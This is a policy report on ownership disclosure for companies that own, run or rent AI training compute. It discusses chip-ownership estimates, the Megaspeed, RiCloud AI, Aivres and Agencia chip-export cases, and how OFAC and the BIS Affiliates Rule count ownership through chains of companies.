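# Disclosing the ownership and history of companies that control large AI training compute

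## Who owns, runs and uses AI training compute

Training compute is the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The term also covers the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. The company that trains a model often does not own those chips. It may rent them from a cloud provider, which may in turn lease them from a company that investors created for the purpose, so a regulator who looks only at the developer will miss the others. Ownership disclosure rules require companies to report who owns them, who controls them and, in some versions, what they did in earlier years. These rules were first developed for bank accounts and securities, and governments have begun to ask similar questions of companies that develop AI or hold the chips for it.

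Chips appeal to regulators partly because they are physical. They occupy buildings, draw power and come from a factory, whereas copies of a program are hard to count. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks computing power, one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Large training sites need many of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at $7 billion and its power needs at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Hardware costs for the leading machines had been nearly doubling every year. Few companies can afford this, so a rule aimed at the largest users of compute would apply to few of them.

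*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating advanced AI through the companies that rent out compute. Governments learn about advanced AI mostly from AI companies' own reports, and those companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. Compute providers are an independent source of information because they already hold billing records and basic technical data. These are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and measure how much compute it used, but they don't reveal what data the developer trained on. Under the proposal, providers would keep records, verify their customers and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues concede that many countries would need to join, since developers could otherwise move to a laxer one. A regulator would also need to know which company to address, and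 for large compute there are usually several plausible candidates.

### Five companies and one training run

Suppose an investment fund creates a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for a single transaction, to buy 20,000 AI chips. At $35,000 each, the chips cost $700 million. That price is within the range given in the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership. The SPV leases the chips to an operator, which runs the data center. The operator rents the capacity in bulk to a reseller, which rents it by the hour to a developer that trains a model.

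| Link | Title to the chips | Power to switch them off | Say over what runs | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | None; it owns the SPV's shares | Only by replacing the SPV's directors | None | The SPV's profits |
| SPV | Holds title | Can end the lease, but needs the operator to act | None | Lease payments from the operator |
| Operator | None | Can cut the power to every machine | Can turn customers away | Bulk rent from the reseller |
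| Reseller | None | Can close the developer's account | Picks the customer, not the program | Hourly fees from the developer |
| Developer | None | Can stop its own run | Chooses the model, the data and the program | Income from the model's users |

In this example, the company that owns the chips has no staff and no access to the machine room. The operator could stop the training run within a minute but may not know that the machines are being used for training. The developer makes all the important decisions about the model but owns nothing in the building. Real contracts divide these powers in other ways, and a lender can become a sixth party by taking the chips as security for a loan.

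Each of these separations occurs in the industry. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, Microsoft acts as a reseller when it obtains compute from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly serve AI customers) and rents it to its own customers. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a data center that the AI developer xAI runs in the Memphis area. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic therefore decides what runs on a competitor's machines. A company can also earn revenue from chips it doesn't control. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shares in the revenue when Microsoft's cloud serves OpenAI models to customers, but it has no operational control over the chips. Companies'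 roles also change. xAI, which now rents out compute, trained its Grok 2 model on chips that belonged to Oracle.

The operator's nationality matters in its own right because international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). If an American company ran the fund's data center in Malaysia, both governments could claim authority over it. Whether either could exercise that authority would depend on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

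### Parents, owners, shells and pass-throughs

Each of the five is a legal entity, meaning an organization that can legally own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A data center is a building, so an order to shut it down has to go to a company. Heim and colleagues chose the legal entity rather than the physical site as their unit of analysis.

Suppose next that one woman holds most of the votes in the fund. She is then the beneficial owner of the SPV, which means the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, directly or through other companies. The fund is the SPV's ultimate parent, the company in the group that no other company controls. The size of stake that counts as ownership or control varies from law to law. A contract between two companies doesn't make one the parent or beneficial owner of the other. The SPV leases chips to the operator but does not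 own it, so the operator has its own parent and beneficial owner, as do the reseller and the developer. Anyone who wants to know who owns or controls the companies involved in this training run therefore has to trace four separate chains of ownership. If the fund had also bought the reseller, the reseller and the SPV would be affiliates, meaning companies under a common controller, and two of the four chains would lead to the same woman.

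A shell company has little or no business, staff or assets of its own. The SPV is a shell on the day it is registered, but the label becomes doubtful once the chips arrive, because the SPV then has $700 million in assets, though still no employees. A pass-through entity, as the term is used here (tax lawyers use it differently), holds chips or a compute contract mainly so that another party can use them. The SPV fits that description for as long as it leases out its chips. The reseller fits it if it signed its contract on behalf of this one developer, but not if it serves two hundred customers on ordinary terms. Both kinds of company have lawful uses, so neither label is proof of wrongdoing, but a regulator who finds such a company will need to look at the other parties involved for the important facts.

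### Dormant companies and idle chips

A dormant entity is a registered company with no significant activity for a stated period, though statutes differ on the period and on what counts as activity. Suppose the reseller began in 2018 as a furniture importer, stopped trading in 2020 and lay dormant on the company register until 2025, when new owners bought it and moved it into chip rental. It now has customers, invoices and a bank balance, so a form covering only current business would reveal nothing unusual. This makes the restarted company harder to deal with than a dormant one. Its registration date makes it look like an established firm, although its record in computing began only in 2025.

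Unused chips are sometimes called dormant too, but "idle" is the better word because it avoids confusing them with dormant companies. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and other chips are converted to H100-equivalents by their peak speed at low-precision arithmetic.) About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, probably had about 79,000 chips waiting for power at that date, although the company itself was active. The SPV in the example, by contrast, does almost nothing while its chips run day and night. Counting idle chips therefore doesn't identify the inactive or restarted companies that rules on corporate history concern.

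### What the facts are for

Governments want ownership facts for three purposes, and a disclosure form that serves one of them can be nearly useless for another.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of parties to whom exports of controlled goods need a license. An official who enforces these rules needs to know who will end up with the chips or use them, where, and who controls that party. In the example, the country of the developer's ultimate parent may be the deciding fact, even though the developer buys no hardware. The official also needs this information before the chips ship, because recovering them from another country is much harder than stopping the shipment.

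Safety duties fall on whoever develops a powerful model. To apply them, a regulator has to find the company that decides what runs and then add up its affiliates' compute. Otherwise, a developer could split a large run among subsidiaries and keep each one below the legal threshold. Heim and colleagues also worry that an AI company with its own data centers might escape scrutiny by classing its use as internal or by not identifying itself as a customer. The fund and the woman behind it hardly matter for this purpose unless they also control the developer.

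Suppose a model causes serious harm in 2028, and by then its developer has run out of money and changed its name. To establish liability, the injured party will want to know who controlled the developer on the day it trained the model, who could have stopped the run, and which of them can pay. That requires a record of the developer's former owners and names, which is lost if a register overwrites old entries with new ones. Heim and colleagues give attribution after an incident as one reason for compute providers to keep records of who used what.

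### How much of the world's compute has a known owner

Public estimates partly identify who holds AI compute. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five companies known in the industry as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

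The ranking of users is quite different from the ranking of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The table lists these estimates, with 90 percent confidence intervals, alongside the companies that own most of the hardware.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
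|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, its parent, with outside investors in one site |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users of AI training compute, own very little of what they use. A list of chip owners would therefore leave them out almost entirely, while a list of developers would not show that Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to them.

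Epoch AI says it knows of no full breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, which probably belongs in large part to dozens of neoclouds. The unattributed share is smaller when AI chips of all makes are counted. Subtracting the hyperscalers, the Chinese companies, CoreWeave (about 4 percent) and xAI (about 3 percent) leaves about 17 percent, or more than 3 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice what OpenAI used.

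Even the attributed part is approximate. Epoch AI works from sales figures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and assigns ownership informally, without legal criteria. It credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI for simplicity, and rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them. The 20,000 chips in the example would probably appear under the operator's name or in the category "Other", and the SPV and the fund would not appear. The 71 percent is therefore an estimate of commercial control, not a record of legal title.

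Operators can be as hard to identify as owners. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. They found no named operator for 53 percent of the projects, which made up 36 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, 48 percent had no named operator, and these made up 25 percent of the investment. Much of this may reflect thin press coverage of small or early projects, since the share without a named operator is smaller when measured by investment, but a quarter of AI investment is still a large share.

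Some of the chips without a known owner were probably smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, while official Nvidia purchases there since 2022 total about 400,000. Epoch assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. They would then all fall within the unattributed 17 percent and make up between a tenth and a half of it. Most of them appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

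## Companies with little history that obtained advanced AI chips

Reporters and prosecutors have traced a few of these smaller buyers in enough detail to ask what a disclosure form would have revealed about each. RiCloud AI, Agencia Comercial Spirits, Aivres and Megaspeed have the fullest public records. All four handle, or plan to handle, hardware from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. As of late November 2026, no criminal charges had been announced against any of them, and only Megaspeed was on the US Entity List.

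### RiCloud AI

RiCloud AI is a data center company in San Jose, California. It had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, according to *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, a November 2026 investigation by CBS News. It has since become a "preferred" cloud partner, which brings priority access to advanced chips, along with software and technical support. Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud AI as American sales. Nvidia did not answer CBS News' questions about how it had checked the company beforehand.

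The parent company, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. Its chairman, Li Qiang, previously chaired Global Switch, a data center company that Australia's Department of Defence dropped in June 2024 over national security concerns. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that this decision concerned Global Switch and is not evidence of wrongdoing by Yuxing or RiCloud AI. The US government has not accused either company of anything.

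A form from the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong (2024) lists the same chairman and chief executive for Yuxing, and gives its substantial shareholders as Unicorn Resources Inc., with 29.80 percent, and Honbridge Holdings, with 14.14 percent. Both shareholders are companies, so a search for the beneficial owner would have to continue through them.

RiCloud AI was a new company, but it belonged to a group that had had an American data center for almost four years. In February 2022 Yuxing InfoTech told investors that RiCloud Corp., an indirect wholly owned subsidiary, had obtained permission to occupy a newly built data center in the United States. RiCloud Corp. later agreed to sell land and property there for $110 million, but the sale lapsed in March 2026, according to Stock News' *Yuxing Infotech (08005) Calls Off Sale of US Land and Property* (2026). An official who looked only at RiCloud AI's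 date of incorporation might have suspected a shell company, but a search for the name would have turned up an established business with a parent in Shenzhen.

### Agencia Comercial Spirits

One of RiCloud AI's customers is a whisky importer, Agencia Comercial Spirits of Taichung, Taiwan. The company began in 2020 and had eight employees when it raised about $7 million on Nasdaq in October 2025, according to a profile by Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows stock market listings. CBS News writes that Agencia listed as an AI company, but the profile describes three lines of business, all in whisky. Agencia's net income for 2025 was $609,000.

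Agencia changed direction less than three months after the listing. On 15 January 2026 it signed a letter of intent to lease AI servers from RiCloud AI. Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced the following month that this was one of two nonbinding letters about possible computing and data center projects. CBS News describes the lease as a signed $120 million deal for 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, so it may have become binding since. In July, subsidiaries of Agencia signed contracts to build a data center in West Java, Indonesia, for $40 million to $50 million and to buy network equipment for $10.1 million, according to Benzinga's *Agencia Commercial Spirits Expands Into AI Computing Infrastructure In Indonesia* (2026).

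CBS News puts Agencia's total data center commitments for 2026 at $488 million to $598 million. Even the lower figure is about 800 times its net income for 2025 and 70 times what it raised from the listing. Agencia's whisky profits can't cover this, so lenders, investors or future customers have to supply the money, and a regulator would learn more from knowing who they are than from knowing Agencia's name. Agencia did not respond to CBS News. In February it had presented the plans as part of a review of opportunities outside its whisky business.

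The commitments came after Li Qiang, the chairman of the parent of the lessor, RiCloud AI, also became chairman of the lessee, Agencia. His holding both positions doesn't by itself make RiCloud AI and Agencia affiliates, since a chairman need not control a company. But a disclosure form that covered only large shareholders would not reveal this connection.

### Aivres

Aivres Systems, also in California, builds servers around Nvidia chips. It is an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a Chinese company in the Inspur group, according to court filings cited by IBTimes UK. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put Inspur Group and several associated companies on the Entity List on national security grounds, and the California subsidiary then changed its name from Inspur Systems to Aivres. The department added more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade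 restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*. Aivres itself is not on the list. Because it is an American company, it also would not obviously fall under the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), which extended such restrictions to foreign companies on the basis of 50 percent ownership.

The sums are much larger than RiCloud AI's. CBS News cites trade records, analyzed by the *New York Times*, in which Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of equipment to Southeast Asian buyers from April 2024 to February 2026. About $3 billion of that was for computers with Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 and which US rules keep out of China. The recipients included the cloud companies Megaspeed and Aolani, which serve the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance. These records do not show that anyone illegally moved restricted chips to China, and Alibaba and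 ByteDance may have only used the machines remotely. Aivres did not respond to requests for comment.

Aivres's new name almost certainly did not mislead Nvidia, which kept working with the company through the change and ranks it as an "elite" partner, the highest tier. But it could have misled a data center landlord or a lender who searched the Entity List for "Aivres" in 2024 and found nothing, because the group was listed under "Inspur". A field for former names is therefore most useful to people dealing with a company for the first time.

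### Megaspeed

The business filings of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that received some of those servers, go back further than 2023, the year often given for its founding. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, for example, writes that the Chinese gaming company 7Road created it that year as an offshore unit. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* also gives 2015 and describes the original business as video games. Megaspeed thus resembles the furniture importer in the earlier example, because a form with only the date of incorporation would have made it look like an eight-year-old firm when it started buying AI chips.

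Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023, according to registry records cited in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. In March, ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, which shares its name with Megaspeed's managing director at the time, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November, it passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company then weeks old, which still holds all 10 million shares. The same man is the sole director of Swiftdata and Megaspeed, and The Straits Times could not reach him. When its reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had occupied the unit for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Neither newspaper names Swiftdata's shareholders, so their reports do not identify Megaspeed's beneficial owner.

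The register was also an unreliable source on who ran Megaspeed. It lists Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023. But Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that US agents interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

Megaspeed's accounts changed almost beyond recognition in a single year:

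| Item in Megaspeed's accounts | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $32.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Total liabilities | $22.9 million | Almost $3 billion |
| Revenue | About zero | $294.3 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

At the end of 2024, Megaspeed owed roughly as much as it owned. It spent only $844,555 in cash on investments that year, which suggests that it obtained most of its new assets on credit. Its auditors gave it unqualified opinions, the most favorable kind, but an audit opinion covers the accuracy of the accounts, not who uses the chips. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

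One of the lenders was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex lent money in 2024 to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year, but the size of Apex's claim is not public. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If that is right, Nvidia knew about the connection when it approved Megaspeed.

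Nvidia gave a very different account of Megaspeed in 2025, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. It told the *New York Times* that companies based outside China wholly owned and ran Megaspeed, that there were no Chinese shareholders, and that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of chips going to China. The statement about shareholders may well be accurate, because Apex was a creditor, and a list of shareholders leaves out creditors even when they have a claim on the whole business.

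The US government investigated Megaspeed for about two years before restricting it. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement in November 2026. Singapore's police have confirmed a separate investigation into suspected breaches of local law.

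On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, filed a notice adding seven companies to the Entity List, with publication in the Federal Register due two days later. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* names them:

- Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore
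- MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix in Malaysia
- Megaspeed (Thailand)

The notice lists 7Road International as an alias of Megaspeed, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. For these seven, the license requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The stated ground is a "significant risk" of involvement in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users, not a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous, denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue all legal avenues.

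Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, expects the listing to have little effect on Megaspeed's purchases, because the notice omits a footnote that normally extends such restrictions to foreign-made goods and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Bureau rejects this reading and says that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made. The Bureau's position looks stronger, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The November 2026 export rule had also just made licenses necessary for shipping such chips to Singapore and Malaysia. If the Bureau is right, the listing's main effect is that officials will probably refuse licenses they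 might otherwise have granted.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Nvidia was selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Swiftdata, which has one director and an address that another business occupies, looks like a shell. Megaspeed had substantial revenue and assets in 2024, so it was hardly a shell by then. It would still be a pass-through company if it held the chips mainly for Alibaba or another Chinese customer, which investigators are trying to determine.

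### Smuggling prosecutions

US prosecutors have also charged individuals with smuggling AI servers to China, including Greg Lui, a California businessman indicted earlier in 2026. He allegedly smuggled controlled chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and has pleaded not guilty. CBS News reports that, according to the indictment, his company bought 100 servers with H100 chips for more than $22 million from an unnamed manufacturer.

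Lui's company, Topmost, advertised itself as an authorized reseller for 2CRSi, a French-owned server maker whose American branch is an elite Nvidia partner. A large server order from Topmost would therefore not have looked out of place, and questions about its former names or business would probably have revealed little. If the allegations are true, a seller needed to know who the end customer was, which is also what a smuggler has most reason to falsify. 2CRSi told its shareholders in November that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a customer "that we ourselves had reported to the authorities". Prosecutors have not accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

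In a second, much larger case, the Justice Department in March 2026 accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, of scheming to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers through a Southeast Asian company. Liaw denies the charges. A man whom prosecutors describe as his fixer pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro says that those involved no longer have any relationship with it and that its current executives knew nothing of the alleged scheme. A customer form offers little protection when someone on the seller's side takes part, as prosecutors allege here, because the person receiving the answers may already know that they are false.

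### Nvidia's change from billing address to headquarters

The breakdown of Nvidia's sales by country depends on which fact about each customer the company records. Nvidia used to go by the customer's billing address, which shows only where the invoice is sent. On that basis, nearly half of its 2024 sales went to the United States, 18 percent to Singapore and 13 percent to China. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*, Nvidia said in April 2025 that its Singapore sales, just under $24 billion, were often to subsidiaries of US customers. It said the products went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan but not to China.

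In November 2025 Nvidia began to classify sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. This attributed an extra $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to China, though the chips themselves had not moved. The Singapore figures imply total sales of roughly $130 billion that year, so China's share rises from 13 percent to about 19 percent. The $7.9 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, because Nvidia can sell graphics cards and less powerful server chips to China without a special license, and the total doesn't separate those sales from any others.

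A customer's headquarters can also be a poor guide to who uses its chips. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the place of delivery may all differ. RiCloud AI counts as an American customer although its parent is in Shenzhen. Megaspeed is headquartered in Singapore, but its users may be elsewhere. Classifying sales by the ultimate parent's headquarters would move RiCloud AI to China, but Megaspeed would stay in Singapore if Swiftdata is its ultimate parent. Only information about Megaspeed's end customers would show how much of its capacity served companies in China.

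### Public facts that no one had to read

For each of these five companies, one fact is the most likely to have alerted a seller or a regulator. In three cases, that fact was already public.

| Company | Most telling fact | Was it public? |
|---|---|---|
| RiCloud AI | Parent in Shenzhen | Yes. Yuxing had named its US subsidiary RiCloud Corp. in Hong Kong filings by 2022 |
| Agencia | Former business | Yes. Its share offering and its own announcements described a whisky company |
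| Aivres | Former name | Yes. Court filings connect it to Inspur, and Inspur Group has been on the Entity List since March 2023 |
| Megaspeed | End customer | No, although company filings recorded its former name and Apex's claim on its subsidiary |
| Topmost | End customer | No |

A new disclosure form would therefore have added little to what Nvidia could already have learned about RiCloud AI or Aivres. No known rule required Nvidia to look up those facts and refuse the sale because of them. The export bureau published guidance in May 2025 listing eleven warning signs of possible diversion (WorldECR, 2025), and Nvidia accepted RiCloud AI as a partner about seven months later. Nvidia has not said what it checked, so it may never have looked into the parent company, or it may have done so and seen no legal obstacle. A disclosure rule would have to address both possibilities by requiring someone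 to read the answers and specifying what must follow, such as a further question about who will use the chips.

The records on these companies are spread across California, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, and they are hard to piece together. CBS News relied on dozens of corporate filings and court records and asked C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that specializes in tracing sanctions violations, to examine the ownership data. A seller with hundreds of customers can't repeat that work for every order. A single form listing a company's parent, former names and main creditors would make the search much easier, even when every item on it is already public somewhere.

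Officials were also slow to act on what they knew. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but it added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed notice. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the companies that matter. Part of the delay was a policy decision that better ownership data would not have changed. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

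### Why the cases give no rate

These cases don't show how often young, renamed or converted companies divert chips. Reporters looked for American companies with Chinese owners, and prosecutors charge the people they catch. The joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, but there is no comparable count of all the companies that bought chips, or of those that diverted them undetected. The cases also overlap. Aivres supplied Megaspeed, and RiCloud AI and Agencia are connected through Li Qiang, so the four best-documented companies are closer to two separate cases than four.

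How useful a company's youth is as a warning sign depends on how many honest customers are equally young, which is not known. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers, of which 20 divert chips, and half of those 20 are less than two years old. If 50 honest customers are also that young, a check on age flags 60 companies, and one in six diverts chips. If 490 are, it flags 500 companies, and only one in fifty does. The known cases are consistent with either scenario. There may well be many honest young companies, because investors routinely create a new special-purpose vehicle (SPV) for each data center they finance.

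The cases also cannot show whether a company's age, parent or former business predicts wrongdoing, because no one has shown that RiCloud AI, Agencia or Aivres diverted any chips. A proper test would take a seller's complete customer list, record those facts for each company at the time of sale, and check where the chips were a year later. Nvidia and the large server makers have the customer lists. Locating the chips would require inspecting ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones.

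## How ownership and control are counted

A company can have thousands of shareholders, so a disclosure rule has to define which of them count as owners. Most rules set a minimum percentage. US securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to report the stake, and New York's disclosure law for AI developers also uses 5 percent. Laws against money laundering commonly use 25 percent. US sanctions extend to companies in which sanctioned parties hold 50 percent or more.

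A lower threshold identifies more owners. At most twenty shareholders can each hold 5 percent of a company, four can each hold 25 percent, and two can each hold 50 percent. The two substantial shareholders of Yuxing InfoTech, RiCloud AI's parent, held 29.80 and 14.14 percent in 2024. A 5 percent rule would cover both, a 25 percent rule only the larger, and a 50 percent rule neither. If two partners each own half of a company, a rule for owners of "50 percent or more" covers both, but a rule for owners of "more than 50 percent" covers neither.

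The rule also has to specify whether the percentage measures votes or share of the company's value, because some shares carry more votes than others. Elon Musk holds 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI, through a class of shares with extra votes, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. His share of the company's value is smaller. If a form says only "percentage owned," a company could report either figure.

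### Following a chain of companies

Large owners often hold their shares through other companies. If X owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B, multiplying the stakes gives X 25 percent of B. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of sanctioned people and companies, and its 50 percent rule extends the freeze to any company in which they own 50 percent or more. If X is sanctioned, OFAC's guidance on this structure treats A as sanctioned too. It then counts A's entire 50 percent of B instead of multiplying the stakes, so the sanctions also apply to B.

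Multiplication gives X's share of the money. If B pays $100 million in dividends and A passes on everything it receives, X gets $25 million. The Treasury's method comes closer to measuring power, because whoever directs A decides how A votes all of its shares in B. The method is cautious, since X may not be able to direct A with exactly half the shares, though it can usually block decisions it dislikes.

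| Structure | X's share by multiplication | Does the Treasury's rule reach the last company? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A, A owns 100% of B | 25% | No |
| X owns 49% of A, A owns 100% of B | 49% | No |
| X owns 51% of A, A owns 51% of B, B owns 51% of C | 13.3% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B, A owns 40% of B | 30% | Yes, since 10% and 40% make 50% |

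An owner can exploit either method. Where a law multiplies stakes and sets a disclosure threshold of 25 percent, three links of 51 percent reduce X's counted stake to 13.3 percent, though X keeps a majority at every step. Five such links reduce it to 3.5 percent, below even a 5 percent threshold. Extra links don't help against the Treasury's method, but a single stake of 49 percent keeps X from being counted as an owner of anything below it, even if every later link is 100 percent.

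Professionals sometimes confuse the two. A practitioner's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, correctly treats a company as blocked when a blocked holding company owns 80 percent of it. But in another example, a sanctioned person owns 60 percent of one company, which owns 60 percent of another, and the article calculates an effective stake of 36 percent. Under the Treasury's guidance, the sanctions cover the lower company, but a compliance officer who compared 36 percent with the 50 percent threshold would clear it.

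A disclosure form should therefore ask for the percentage at every link, not only the product of those percentages. The first two rows of the table both give 25 percent, yet the Treasury's rule covers B in only one of them. An official can apply either method to the individual stakes but can't work out those stakes from the final 25 percent.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule applies the Treasury's method to export controls. Under the older standard, an Entity List entry restricted only the named company and any branch that wasn't a separate legal entity. A separately registered subsidiary could keep buying goods until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it by name. BIS explained in its September 2025 Federal Register notice that restricted companies could set up new companies to receive the goods, and that it spent considerable effort adding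 these to the list afterward.

The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which Entity List companies own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. It adds separate stakes together, even if their owners are unconnected. The National Law Review gives the example of two Entity List companies that own 30 percent and 20 percent of the same business, which would be restricted because the stakes total 50 percent.

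BIS gives a longer example in its notice. Company A, whose license applications officials would presumptively refuse, owns 35 percent of company C. Company B, whose applications they would judge case by case, owns 15 percent. The rule covers C and applies the stricter terms, those for A. It would do the same if A held the 15 percent and B the 35 percent, so a fairly small shareholder can determine how strictly officials treat the whole company. The rule also covers company D, of which C owns half, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of D.

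The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November under a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earth minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) emphasizes that BIS has not withdrawn or changed the rule, so it will return unless BIS acts again. It may well not return on that date, because both governments have tied it to their trade talks.

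Until then, the older standard applies, which helps explain why BIS named seven companies separately when it restricted Megaspeed in November 2026. If Megaspeed registered a new subsidiary in December, that subsidiary would not be on the Entity List, although other controls on advanced chips could still apply to it.

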